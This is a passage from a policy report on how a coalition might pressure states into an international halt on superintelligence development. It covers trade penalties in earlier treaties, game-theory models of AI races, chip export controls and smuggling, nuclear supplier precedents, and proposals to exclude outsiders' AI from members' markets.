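Real treaties have used narrower penalties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and UNEP's *Article 4* gives the treaty's rules on trade with non-members. Each member had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989. Developing-country members had to stop exporting them to non-members from 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members, unless they objected to the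 list.

A halt could copy two refinements from the later paragraphs of the article. A state that had not signed could escape the ban if the members found that it was complying with the controls anyway and had submitted data to prove it. And a state that had signed the original treaty still counted as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted, so members had to accept new controls as the treaty tightened or face the ban on those chemicals.

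Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 163 ratifications by 1997. It described the use of trade restrictions as novel, but also listed a financing mechanism, a procedure for gradually tightening the controls and a system for handling violations among the treaty's innovations. Poor countries that joined could get money as well as avoid a trade ban. Chemical companies had also begun to sell substitutes, which made the obligation cheaper to meet.

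It is therefore hard to say how many countries joined because of Article 4. Barrett's review of existing treaties, which Nordhaus summarises, offers some evidence in its favour. It found that very few treaties on global public goods had made countries do much more than they would have done anyway, and that those few included penalties from outside the treaty's own subject, such as trade restrictions. But the pattern rests on a small number of cases, and negotiators may simply have been willing to write penalties into the treaties that states already liked.

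Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman studied a related kind of pressure. They identified which regional trade agreements signed since 1987 required states to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the protocol, and compared how quickly countries ratified. They found that these agreements were associated with faster ratification. Because their study covers wider trade deals, it supports the general idea of tying a treaty to trade more than it supports Article 4.

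Practitioners believe such rules work. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the plastics treaty negotiations, says that these rules encourage states to ratify and stop outsiders from profiting from the members' efforts. It cites the treaties on endangered species, hazardous waste and ozone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a closer parallel because it deals with a security threat. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. Members may transfer the most dangerous, such as nerve agents, only to one another and only for a few permitted purposes. Since 2000, the convention has also banned them from trading chemicals on the second list, mostly ingredients with limited commercial uses, with non-members. They may sell chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, to non-members that certify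 how they will use them.

American chemical firms lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly because they feared losing exports under its limits on trade with non-members. The limits worked as intended on the United States, which had a large chemical industry and no wish to keep chemical weapons. More than 190 states have joined. Egypt and North Korea have not, and Israel signed but never ratified. Syria stayed out for sixteen years and joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. The trade limits seem to have worked on states that had little use for chemical weapons, and to have made no visible difference where a government thought it needed them.

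### A joining condition, with invented numbers

The same comparison can be written as a simple rule for a halt. A state joins if

A + R > G + V

where A is the trade and chip access that it keeps by joining, R is the risk that it avoids, G is the AI gains that it gives up, and V is the cost of inspection, including any secrets that inspectors might learn. R covers only the danger that the state's own joining removes. A country that could never have built a superintelligence has an R close to zero, however frightened it is, because its signature changes nothing about the danger.

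The table applies this rule to three imaginary states, which decide in turn after the United States and some allies have halted. All the numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| State deciding | Already halted | A: access kept | R: risk avoided | G: AI gains given up | V: inspection | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trading economy | Founders | 20 | 0 | 6 | 2 | +12, joins |
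| Chip-rich middle power | Founders | 50 | 5 | 45 | 12 | −2, stays out |
| Chip-rich middle power | Founders and small economy | 54 | 5 | 45 | 12 | +2, joins |
| Rival great power | Founders and small economy | 165 | 70 | 350 | 40 | −155, stays out |
| Rival great power | Everyone else | 240 | 90 | 450 | 40 | −160, stays out |

A small economy joins for the trade benefits. It had no prospect of building a frontier model, so it gives up only some cheap foreign AI services.

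The middle power has more to lose, because it must stop its own AI programme and stop selling chips to the rival. It refuses to join when only the founders have halted. When the small economy joins, the coalition controls slightly more of the middle power's trade, and that is enough to change its mind. A member that matters little by itself can therefore be important because its joining leads others to join.

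Retaliation would undo this. If the rival imposed trade losses of 15 on the small economy, that economy's balance would fall from +12 to −3 and it would stay out. The middle power would then stay out too, and the coalition would never grow beyond its founders.

The rival's numbers come from three assumptions. Being first to superintelligence is worth 500 to it. It has a 30% chance of being first if everybody races, 70% if the founders stop, and 90% if the middle power stops too. It thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost it 1,000, including the lost prize.

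When the middle power joins, the coalition can deny the rival another 75 units of trade and chips, and the rival's own project accounts for another 20 units of risk that it could avoid by joining. But the prize for racing alone grows by 100 units. Although the coalition has grown at every step, the rival, which is the state that matters most, is now 5 units further from joining.

This result depends on the numbers. The rival would join if the access at stake were worth more than 400 to it, or if it put the chance of disaster above about 28%. Convincing the rival's leaders that superintelligence is dangerous might therefore be as effective as a lot of extra trade pressure. Other members' promises to stop would not persuade the rival to join, because a state that races for the prize is more likely to win it each time a competitor drops out. By contrast, a state that races mainly because it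 fears losing would become easier to recruit as its competitors stopped.

### Why one missing member matters more than with carbon

In most climate models, a coalition that stops growing is still useful. In Nordhaus's model, damage is proportional to the world's total emissions, so a ton that Canada avoids does the same good whatever China does. The OECD points out that ozone-depleting chemicals likewise do the same damage wherever they are released. A treaty that covers 60% of emissions can therefore bring roughly 60% of the benefit.

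The danger from superintelligence does not add up this way, because a single system that escaped control could harm everyone. Suppose that k states each build one, and that each has the same independent chance p of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each builder has a 10% chance of causing disaster, five builders bring a total risk of 41% and one brings 10%. A partial treaty that stopped four of the five would therefore remove about three quarters of the danger. If each builder's chance is 95%, five builders make disaster practically certain, but one alone still brings a 95% risk, so stopping the other four would achieve almost nothing beyond some delay.

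The value of a partial halt therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks each project is. People who think that anyone who builds a superintelligence will probably kill everyone have the most reason to want a halt but gain the least from an incomplete one. Scher and colleagues hold this view, so they insist that a halt must eventually reach every country.

Their position also means that a halt can't tolerate holdouts as other treaties can. Nordhaus considers a climate in which damage becomes unlimited if emissions pass some threshold. Many different combinations of cuts could keep the world below it, so the coalition might survive one departure, though not several countries coming and going. If one builder is enough for disaster, a halt works only if everyone who could build joins.

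In a climate treaty, each country can tell itself that its own emissions hardly matter, but the last country still building a superintelligence decides alone whether anyone takes the risk. If its leaders share the coalition's fears, they have a strong reason to stop.

### What would move the rival

Several recent papers model this last decision, usually with two states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have a leader and a laggard that each choose between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. The important quantity is C, the cost of losing control compared with the value of winning safely. The laggard pauses alongside a paused leader only if

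C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the safety level of a racing state, which the paper sets at 0.85. P is the leader's chance of winning if both states do the same thing. B measures how much speed a state gains by racing and equals (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty about the technology.

Roussel and colleagues consider a case in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (W = 1 and B = 1.5). If the leader starts with an 88% chance of winning, the odds become 62 to 38 when it pauses and the laggard races. According to their formulas, the leader will pause even against a racing rival once C is above 1.35, but the laggard will keep racing against a paused leader until C is above 3.56. Between those values only the leader pauses, an outcome they call "Subversion". A halt that begins with the United States and its allies could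 easily have that outcome.

The two sides can choose differently even if both think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, because racing more than triples the laggard's chance of winning. The easiest way to lower the laggard's threshold for pausing is to make losing the race less painful. If the winner's advantage were 0.7 instead of 1, for example because the leader had credibly promised to share the benefits, the laggard would pause once C passed about 2.2.

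The model probably understates the temptation in a real halt, because in the model a pausing state can still reach superintelligence first by working carefully, which a permanent halt would rule out. The model also leaves out trade and chips, the coalition's main tools, and treats the contest as a single decision.

If the two states are equally strong, the same settings make two outcomes stable for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9, one where both pause and one where both race. Each state would rather pause if it were sure the other would too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the real contest is like this. On its view, a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop, and the fear of war with a rival might be enough to enforce a pause. The coalition would then need good inspections more than sanctions. But this requires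 leaders on both sides to be convinced of the danger and to know that the other side is too, and the rival in the table, who puts the risk at 10%, is not convinced.

Rivals who want an agreement may still be unable to reach one if monitoring costs too much. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly while the other waits, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances secretly. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause over a race, so it will accept monitoring costs up to that amount. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time, because a government that is caught loses most of what it hoped to win. But if monitoring cost twice as much as Gan assumes, no agreement would be possible, even though both countries would prefer one to a race. Gan chose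 these payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the main ones.

A state leading the race to superintelligence can ask for concessions in return for stopping. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might gain by signing a treaty, and suggests that a state that is behind could offer concessions to a leader that hesitates to sign. A coalition that halts first loses this leverage unless it can threaten to start again.

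That threat could make a large difference. Suppose the founders and the middle power in the table say they will resume their programmes unless the rival joins by a certain date, and the rival believes them. Its alternative to joining is now an ordinary race that it has a 30% chance of winning, so the AI gains it would give up by joining fall from 450 to 150. Joining would also let it avoid the 10% risk that somebody's superintelligence causes a disaster, and avoiding that risk is worth 100 to it. If the coalition still withheld the same trade and chips, the balance would be 240 + 100 in favour of joining against 150 + 40, and the rival would join.

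The rival has to believe that the coalition would carry out its threat to restart development. Gan finds that restarting is worthwhile for a country if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. Gan's numbers meet this condition when the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race. If that chance rose above about 53% and nothing else changed, restarting would no longer be worthwhile and the threat would be a bluff. The governments most convinced that superintelligence would be fatal would therefore find it hardest to make the threat credible. They would have to rely on what they could withhold from the rival, beginning with chips.

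## Can chip supply be made conditional on joining?

Under conditional supply, members would sell advanced chips, and the machines that make them, only to states that accept the halt and its checks. This would put pressure on a state only if it couldn't get the same things elsewhere. Companies in many countries contribute to an AI chip, and the consulting firm Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer. A few steps are chokepoints that only one firm or a handful can perform. Nearly all of those firms are in the United States or in places that rely on it for security.

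### Who controls the chokepoints

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Controlling chip design gives limited leverage, though, because Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series. Huawei has more trouble getting good chips made in large numbers than designing them.

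TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading American chips. Its process for Nvidia's newest generation fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the best process China's SMIC has in mass production fits 113 million, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. SMIC is behind mainly because it lacks ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Export controls keep those machines out of China, and Epoch doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC can fit more transistors on a chip with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but that is slower and costs more.

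A fast processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both, and in Epoch's model the stockpile runs out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

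Memory is therefore probably the founders' best source of leverage for the next two years, which makes South Korea an especially valuable member. That leverage will weaken as Chinese memory factories expand. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, by which time Huawei's main constraint will increasingly be its weaker processors.

Taiwan is a more awkward partner. Most governments don't recognize it as a state, so it could hardly sign a treaty that China is supposed to join later. The founders would need a side agreement with Taiwan, and China would surely object to it.

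### How far the law reaches

American law already covers most of this chain, including the parts abroad. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States controls an item made abroad if the item, or the equipment that produced it, is the direct product of American technology or software. Suppose a British firm designs an advanced AI chip and TSMC makes it with American tools. Since November 2026 the firm has generally needed an American licence to sell that chip to a Brazilian company, even though none of the three companies is American.

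In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chips. That category includes every chip made on American machines, which is effectively all the world's chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 study by the think tank CSIS.

The United States could therefore, in principle, make the supply of AI chips conditional on joining a halt without asking its allies, but it would need foreign companies to obey the rule and foreign customs officers to enforce it. After the first large round of export controls on China in October 2022, an American official conceded to Reuters that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join in.

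The allies have weaker legal tools than the United States. They can all put particular products on a control list, as the Netherlands did for chipmaking machines in June 2023, using an article of EU law that lets member states restrict exports for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that year, under a trade law from 1949. But CSIS found no ally with a real equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The EU had no list of forbidden buyers, so it had to use sanctions law against particular companies.

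Allied controls on how a buyer uses a product mostly covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes. A halt would need broader controls, because the same chips can serve a permitted chatbot or carry out a forbidden training run. Governments might argue that superintelligence should be treated as a weapon of mass destruction. The United States made a similar stretch in October 2022, when it decided that helping China produce advanced chips could count as supporting such weapons. Most allied parliaments would probably still have to pass new laws.

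The existing international export-control system would not help much. Exporters coordinate controls on military and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which adds items only by consensus. That process can take three years, and Russia, as a member, could block any addition. The founding document also rules out controls aimed at any state or group of states.

### How a sale would work

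Suppose the founders have passed the necessary laws, and a middle power outside the coalition wants 50,000 Nvidia chips for a national data centre. Before it could buy them, it would have to ban large training runs, register its big clusters and admit inspectors. The inspectors would need access to every large cluster in the country, including any the founders had not supplied. Otherwise the buyer could run its hospitals and banks on the imported chips and use its other chips to train a forbidden model. This matters most for a state that makes its own chips, as China does.

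Somebody then has to issue the licence. For American technology, that is currently the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose policy can change quickly. Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. The Bureau imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025 and relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. A government considering whether to give up its frontier AI programme would notice how quickly Washington had cut off and restored a legal product. It might also decide, as Beijing apparently did, that it didn't want to depend on that product.

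Belfield's proposed international agency would make supply more dependable if the exporting governments agreed to license sales automatically to any country that passed the agency's checks. Buyers would know in advance how to keep their supply, and no single exporter could cut them off over an unrelated dispute. But the founders would have to give up some discretion over their most valuable export.

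After delivery, inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia inventoried its sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Investigative reporters have raised the possibility that some went to China, though this remains an allegation. Nvidia found the gap only after the chips had left the sites where they belonged, so inspectors under a halt would also need the monitoring equipment described earlier.

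### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company doesn't need to own chips to train a model on them. Until recently, American controls largely let Chinese firms rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, subject to some checks on uses and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closes part of this gap.

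Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

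The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 10^15 operations per second each, these would take about 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. A halt with limits that strict would need a much lower threshold for rented chips.

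The Bureau adds up computing power across data centres that work together, but a customer could apparently still rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected companies. To catch that, cloud companies would have to report large customers to a common authority that could add up their purchases. Training a model across separate companies' networks would be slower and harder, but someone might manage it, so the halt's rules should cover that possibility.

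### What happens after a breach

If the founders responded to a breach by stopping sales, that would keep the buyer from expanding, but the chips already in its data centres would still work. A buyer with 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, long before a ban on new deliveries had any effect. Members would therefore have to learn of a forbidden run almost immediately or be able to disable the chips remotely, for example through the regularly renewed licences that Scher and colleagues mention.

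Cutting off supplies is more useful against governments that let others cheat. The November rule lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including American import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. The Bureau can also blacklist the companies involved. The coalition could use the same measures against a member that ignored smuggling through its ports. It should define the offences in advance, as the middle-powers treaty does, because a small country might otherwise suspect it was being punished for displeasing Washington.

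### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear exporters have made supply conditional in this way for more than thirty years. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their sales. At first, many of them required inspections only of the items they sold. In 1992 the group agreed to supply reactors and nuclear fuel only to states that put all their nuclear material under international inspection, a condition called full-scope safeguards. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers were exempt.

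India refused full inspections. By 2008 it was so short of uranium that its reactors were running far below capacity, but it had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted full inspections in the early 1990s, though probably more because of changes of government than because of the rule. The rule penalized refusal, but not enough to persuade a government that regarded its weapons as essential.

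The suppliers then weakened the rule by relying on its exceptions for contracts signed before 1992 and for supplies that a reactor needed for safety. Russia built two large reactors in India under a 1988 agreement, and in 2001 it sold India fuel for another plant on safety grounds, although most of the group objected. China joined the group in 2004 and afterwards supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which it described as part of an earlier deal.

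In September 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from full-scope safeguards. India would open its civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, but keep its military facilities closed. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, among others, wanted stricter terms but gave way. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, and several suppliers wanted its business. Pakistan soon asked for the same treatment.

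A chip coalition might find supply easier to control than nuclear suppliers did, because many countries could sell uranium or reactors, whereas nobody can replace ASML or the leading memory makers at short notice. But a founding member could still want an exemption for a friendly government, perhaps one that would admit inspectors to its commercial data centres but not its military ones. The military data centres would then be an ideal place to hide a forbidden training run.

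### American attempts so far

No American law makes chip supply conditional on stopping AI development. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week, is the closest officials have come to a worldwide licensing system. It would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled chips and the parameters of some advanced models. After protests from industry and from American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. A November 2026 rule formally abolished it.

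A smaller programme from 2024 has more of the features a halt would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offered trusted foreign data centres advance approval, so exporters wouldn't need a separate licence for every shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure. A coalition could keep that structure but ask the host government to ban dangerous training instead.

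The Gulf states show how this kind of bargain can work. In 2023 the United States put Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in groups of countries that need chip licences, as the analyst Lennart Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, the Emirati G42 and the Saudi Humain, on condition that they meet American security and reporting requirements. Both countries have plenty of money and electricity but no advanced chip industry, so they had good reason to accept. They did not have to give up any AI work, so their acceptance is little evidence of what they would concede in a halt.

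The November 2026 rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where chip exports need a licence, because the Bureau thinks chips sold there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own operations in those countries if they file reports. The rule therefore depends partly on who owns the data centre, whereas a halt would have to apply the same limits to American-owned and Malaysian-owned data centres.

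Policy on direct sales to China has moved back and forth. The United States has required licences for the most powerful chips since 2022 and normally refuses them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how applications are reviewed. By April, Epoch described the controls as looser on paper, with an uncertain effect on shipments.

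Two bills in Congress would set stricter terms, for nearly opposite reasons. The Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes national safeguards. It would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to any country without laws that protect workers and the environment and protect humanity from AI risks. The sponsors say in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, that this would stop a global race to build an AI that destroys the planet.

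A country could regain access by changing its laws, but the announcement describes no inspections to check whether it enforces them. The conditions also cover too many different issues. A government willing to stop its superintelligence programme could still lose access to chips because of weak environmental law, and the extra demands would make it harder to win support for a halt. Many American allies might not meet the conditions on the day they took effect.

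The second bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which the Republican Jim Banks introduced in April with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. It would require a separate licence for every sale of advanced AI chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to companies they own. The Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before issuing it and certify that the buyer would not help its country's military, intelligence or surveillance services. The bill would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until the administration delivers an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

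According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the most capable chips would remain off limits to these countries under any circumstances, so China could not earn access to them by accepting a halt. Even for weaker chips, the department would have to certify that the sale would not harm America's lead in installed computing power. Trusted American companies would get quicker approval to export to allies. The bill would give Congress tools useful to a coalition, including clear technical thresholds and regular reports, but its purpose is to help the United States win the race.

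### What China would have without new chips

The United States would start with a large advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone there and about 10% has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, so the coalition's founders would spend much of their effort checking American companies.

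Refusing to sell chips to a country sets it back more each year because the market is growing. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China could neither buy nor make any more chips while the rest of the world continued at that pace, its share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 10% to about 4% in a year. A halt might slow that growth, and China would then lose less by staying out.

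Smuggling also reduces what a country loses by staying out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with indictments and news investigations, which describe the diversion of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, and made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Its combined estimate is about 660,000 H100 equivalents, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

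Trade records offer some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of smuggling cases under a system that relies heavily on companies to check their own customers. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also points to resale through third countries and weak screening at overseas chip factories. The November rule tries to address both problems. A larger coalition would leave fewer outside countries where smugglers could resell chips, but it would presumably also raise the price of a smuggled chip.

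China's own chip production is small compared with Nvidia's but large in absolute terms. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, which are more powerful and equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be under 4% of Nvidia's in H100 equivalents. Some of Huawei's 2026 output still uses foreign memory, which a stricter coalition would try to cut off.

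Chinese companies already run large sites on these chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, all from Ascend chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A larger Chinese site at Ulanqab, possibly for ByteDance, has a capacity of about 123,000 H100 equivalents, and its operator says it handles training, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

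TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them to run models for customers and currently has no plans to train on them. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would add roughly as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek said in December that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

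The table shows how long these chips would need to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP and to complete the hypothetical run of 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that each H100 equivalent performs 10^15 operations per second without interruption.

| Chips | H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| American threshold for rented chips at one data centre | 760 | 15 days | 36 years |
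| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 3.4 hours | 4 months |
| Ulanqab site | 123,000 | 2.3 hours | 12 weeks |
| Estimated chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 25 minutes | 15 days |
| Huawei's estimated output in 2026 | 880,000 | 19 minutes | 11 days |

Real runs would take longer than the table suggests. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips do less useful work than their specifications suggest, and nobody could use the smuggled chips or a whole year's production as one machine. But even if a run at Horinger took three times as long as in the table, China could finish the larger run in about a year at a single site it already operates.

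Less than 4% of Nvidia's output is far too little for China to match the United States in AI services, but it is plenty for a few very large training runs. Making chip supply conditional on joining the halt could hurt Chinese businesses if China stayed out, but it would not prevent a determined government from continuing to pursue superintelligence. The threat of losing chips would matter more to Beijing if its main goal were spreading AI through its economy rather than being first to superintelligence.

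The founders would also have less to offer if they sold many chips before the halt began, because they could no longer use those chips as a reward for joining. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so that many would equal about one and a half times all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025.

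## Can non-members' AI be kept out of members' markets?

Cutting off chips would hurt China without stopping it, so a coalition would want other forms of pressure. One is market exclusion, in which members refuse to buy AI models and services from states that have not accepted the halt. This would make an outsider's next model less profitable and protect members' companies from cheaper competitors. MIRI also wants it for safety, because an outsider may build a model more capable than anything members allow, and members would take on extra danger just by running it.

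### Four ways in

Most foreign AI arrives as a paid service. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the customer's software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). Members could police business customers fairly well, because large buyers leave contracts and invoices and often buy through a few big cloud companies. Individuals who use foreign bank cards and software that hides their location would be harder to stop, but developers earn little from them.

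Apple and Google distribute most phone apps. Under a 2024 American law, app stores that carried the Chinese-owned video app TikTok faced fines of $5,000 per user. Both companies removed TikTok in January 2025 and restored it in February, after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. App stores can therefore block a foreign app quickly, but they will keep it blocked only while the government wants them to.

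AI also comes inside imported goods, which customs officers can help keep out. A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars cars with Chinese or Russian automated-driving software, starting with the 2027 model year. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its list of equipment that threatens national security. It has also barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). The drone and robot rules apply to allies' products as well as China's, so a coalition would have to rewrite them to favour members.

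Open-weight models are the hardest to keep out. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. It fits on a portable disk, and a good office connection can download it in about an hour and a half. After that, the user needs nothing from China. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, notes that export controls generally exempt software in the public domain. Officials also see very little of the data that crosses borders, so enforcing controls on it takes special investigations, such as forensic audits of a company's computers.

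Members could monitor the machines that run the models instead of the downloads. Holding R1 in memory takes nine H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and serving a large company takes many more. Cloud companies could refuse to host listed models, and inspectors who already watch big clusters for forbidden training could check what else runs there. But MIRI's draft treaty requires registration only above 16 H100s, so a small firm could run R1 without registering. Developers also publish smaller models that run on a desktop computer. Exclusion would probably keep foreign open models out of banks, hospitals and government offices, but not out of small businesses.

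Beijing may limit this channel itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The same account said that websites and phone apps were exempt from the proposed rules, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If China enforced the rules strictly, its AI would reach foreigners mainly through online services, which members can block most easily. But the quick registration of two leading developers suggests that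 China does not plan to enforce them strictly.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most detailed scheme for market exclusion, called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would examine each state's AI laws and its ability to enforce them, and certify the states that met agreed minimum standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to them.

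Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell Germany a car with a Chinese voice assistant. If China had no certificate, Germany would refuse the car, even though South Korea had one and the carmaker had broken no Korean law. To sell the car there, the carmaker would have to use a different assistant. The rule would therefore put pressure on Chinese developers through their foreign customers.

The organization would certify states rather than companies because governments do not want foreign inspectors inside their leading laboratories. National regulators would deal with the companies and protect their secrets, and small states could ask the organization to monitor firms on their behalf. This arrangement would work better for ordinary safety rules than for a halt. The United States would probably not accept a Chinese regulator's word that nobody in China was secretly training a superintelligence,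 which is why MIRI's draft puts inspectors from both countries in the data centres.

As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring developers to get a licence to train a model with more than about 10^24 FLOP. MIRI would ban training above the same threshold. A coalition could therefore adopt the whole certification scheme and replace the licence with a ban.

The scheme has a clever way of dealing with members that would rather not punish anyone. Normally, states have to muster the political will for each new penalty, and each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under the stronger version of the proposal, a state would have to write the import and export bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. The penalties would then apply by default, and a member that wanted to spare a friendly outsider would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager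 and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

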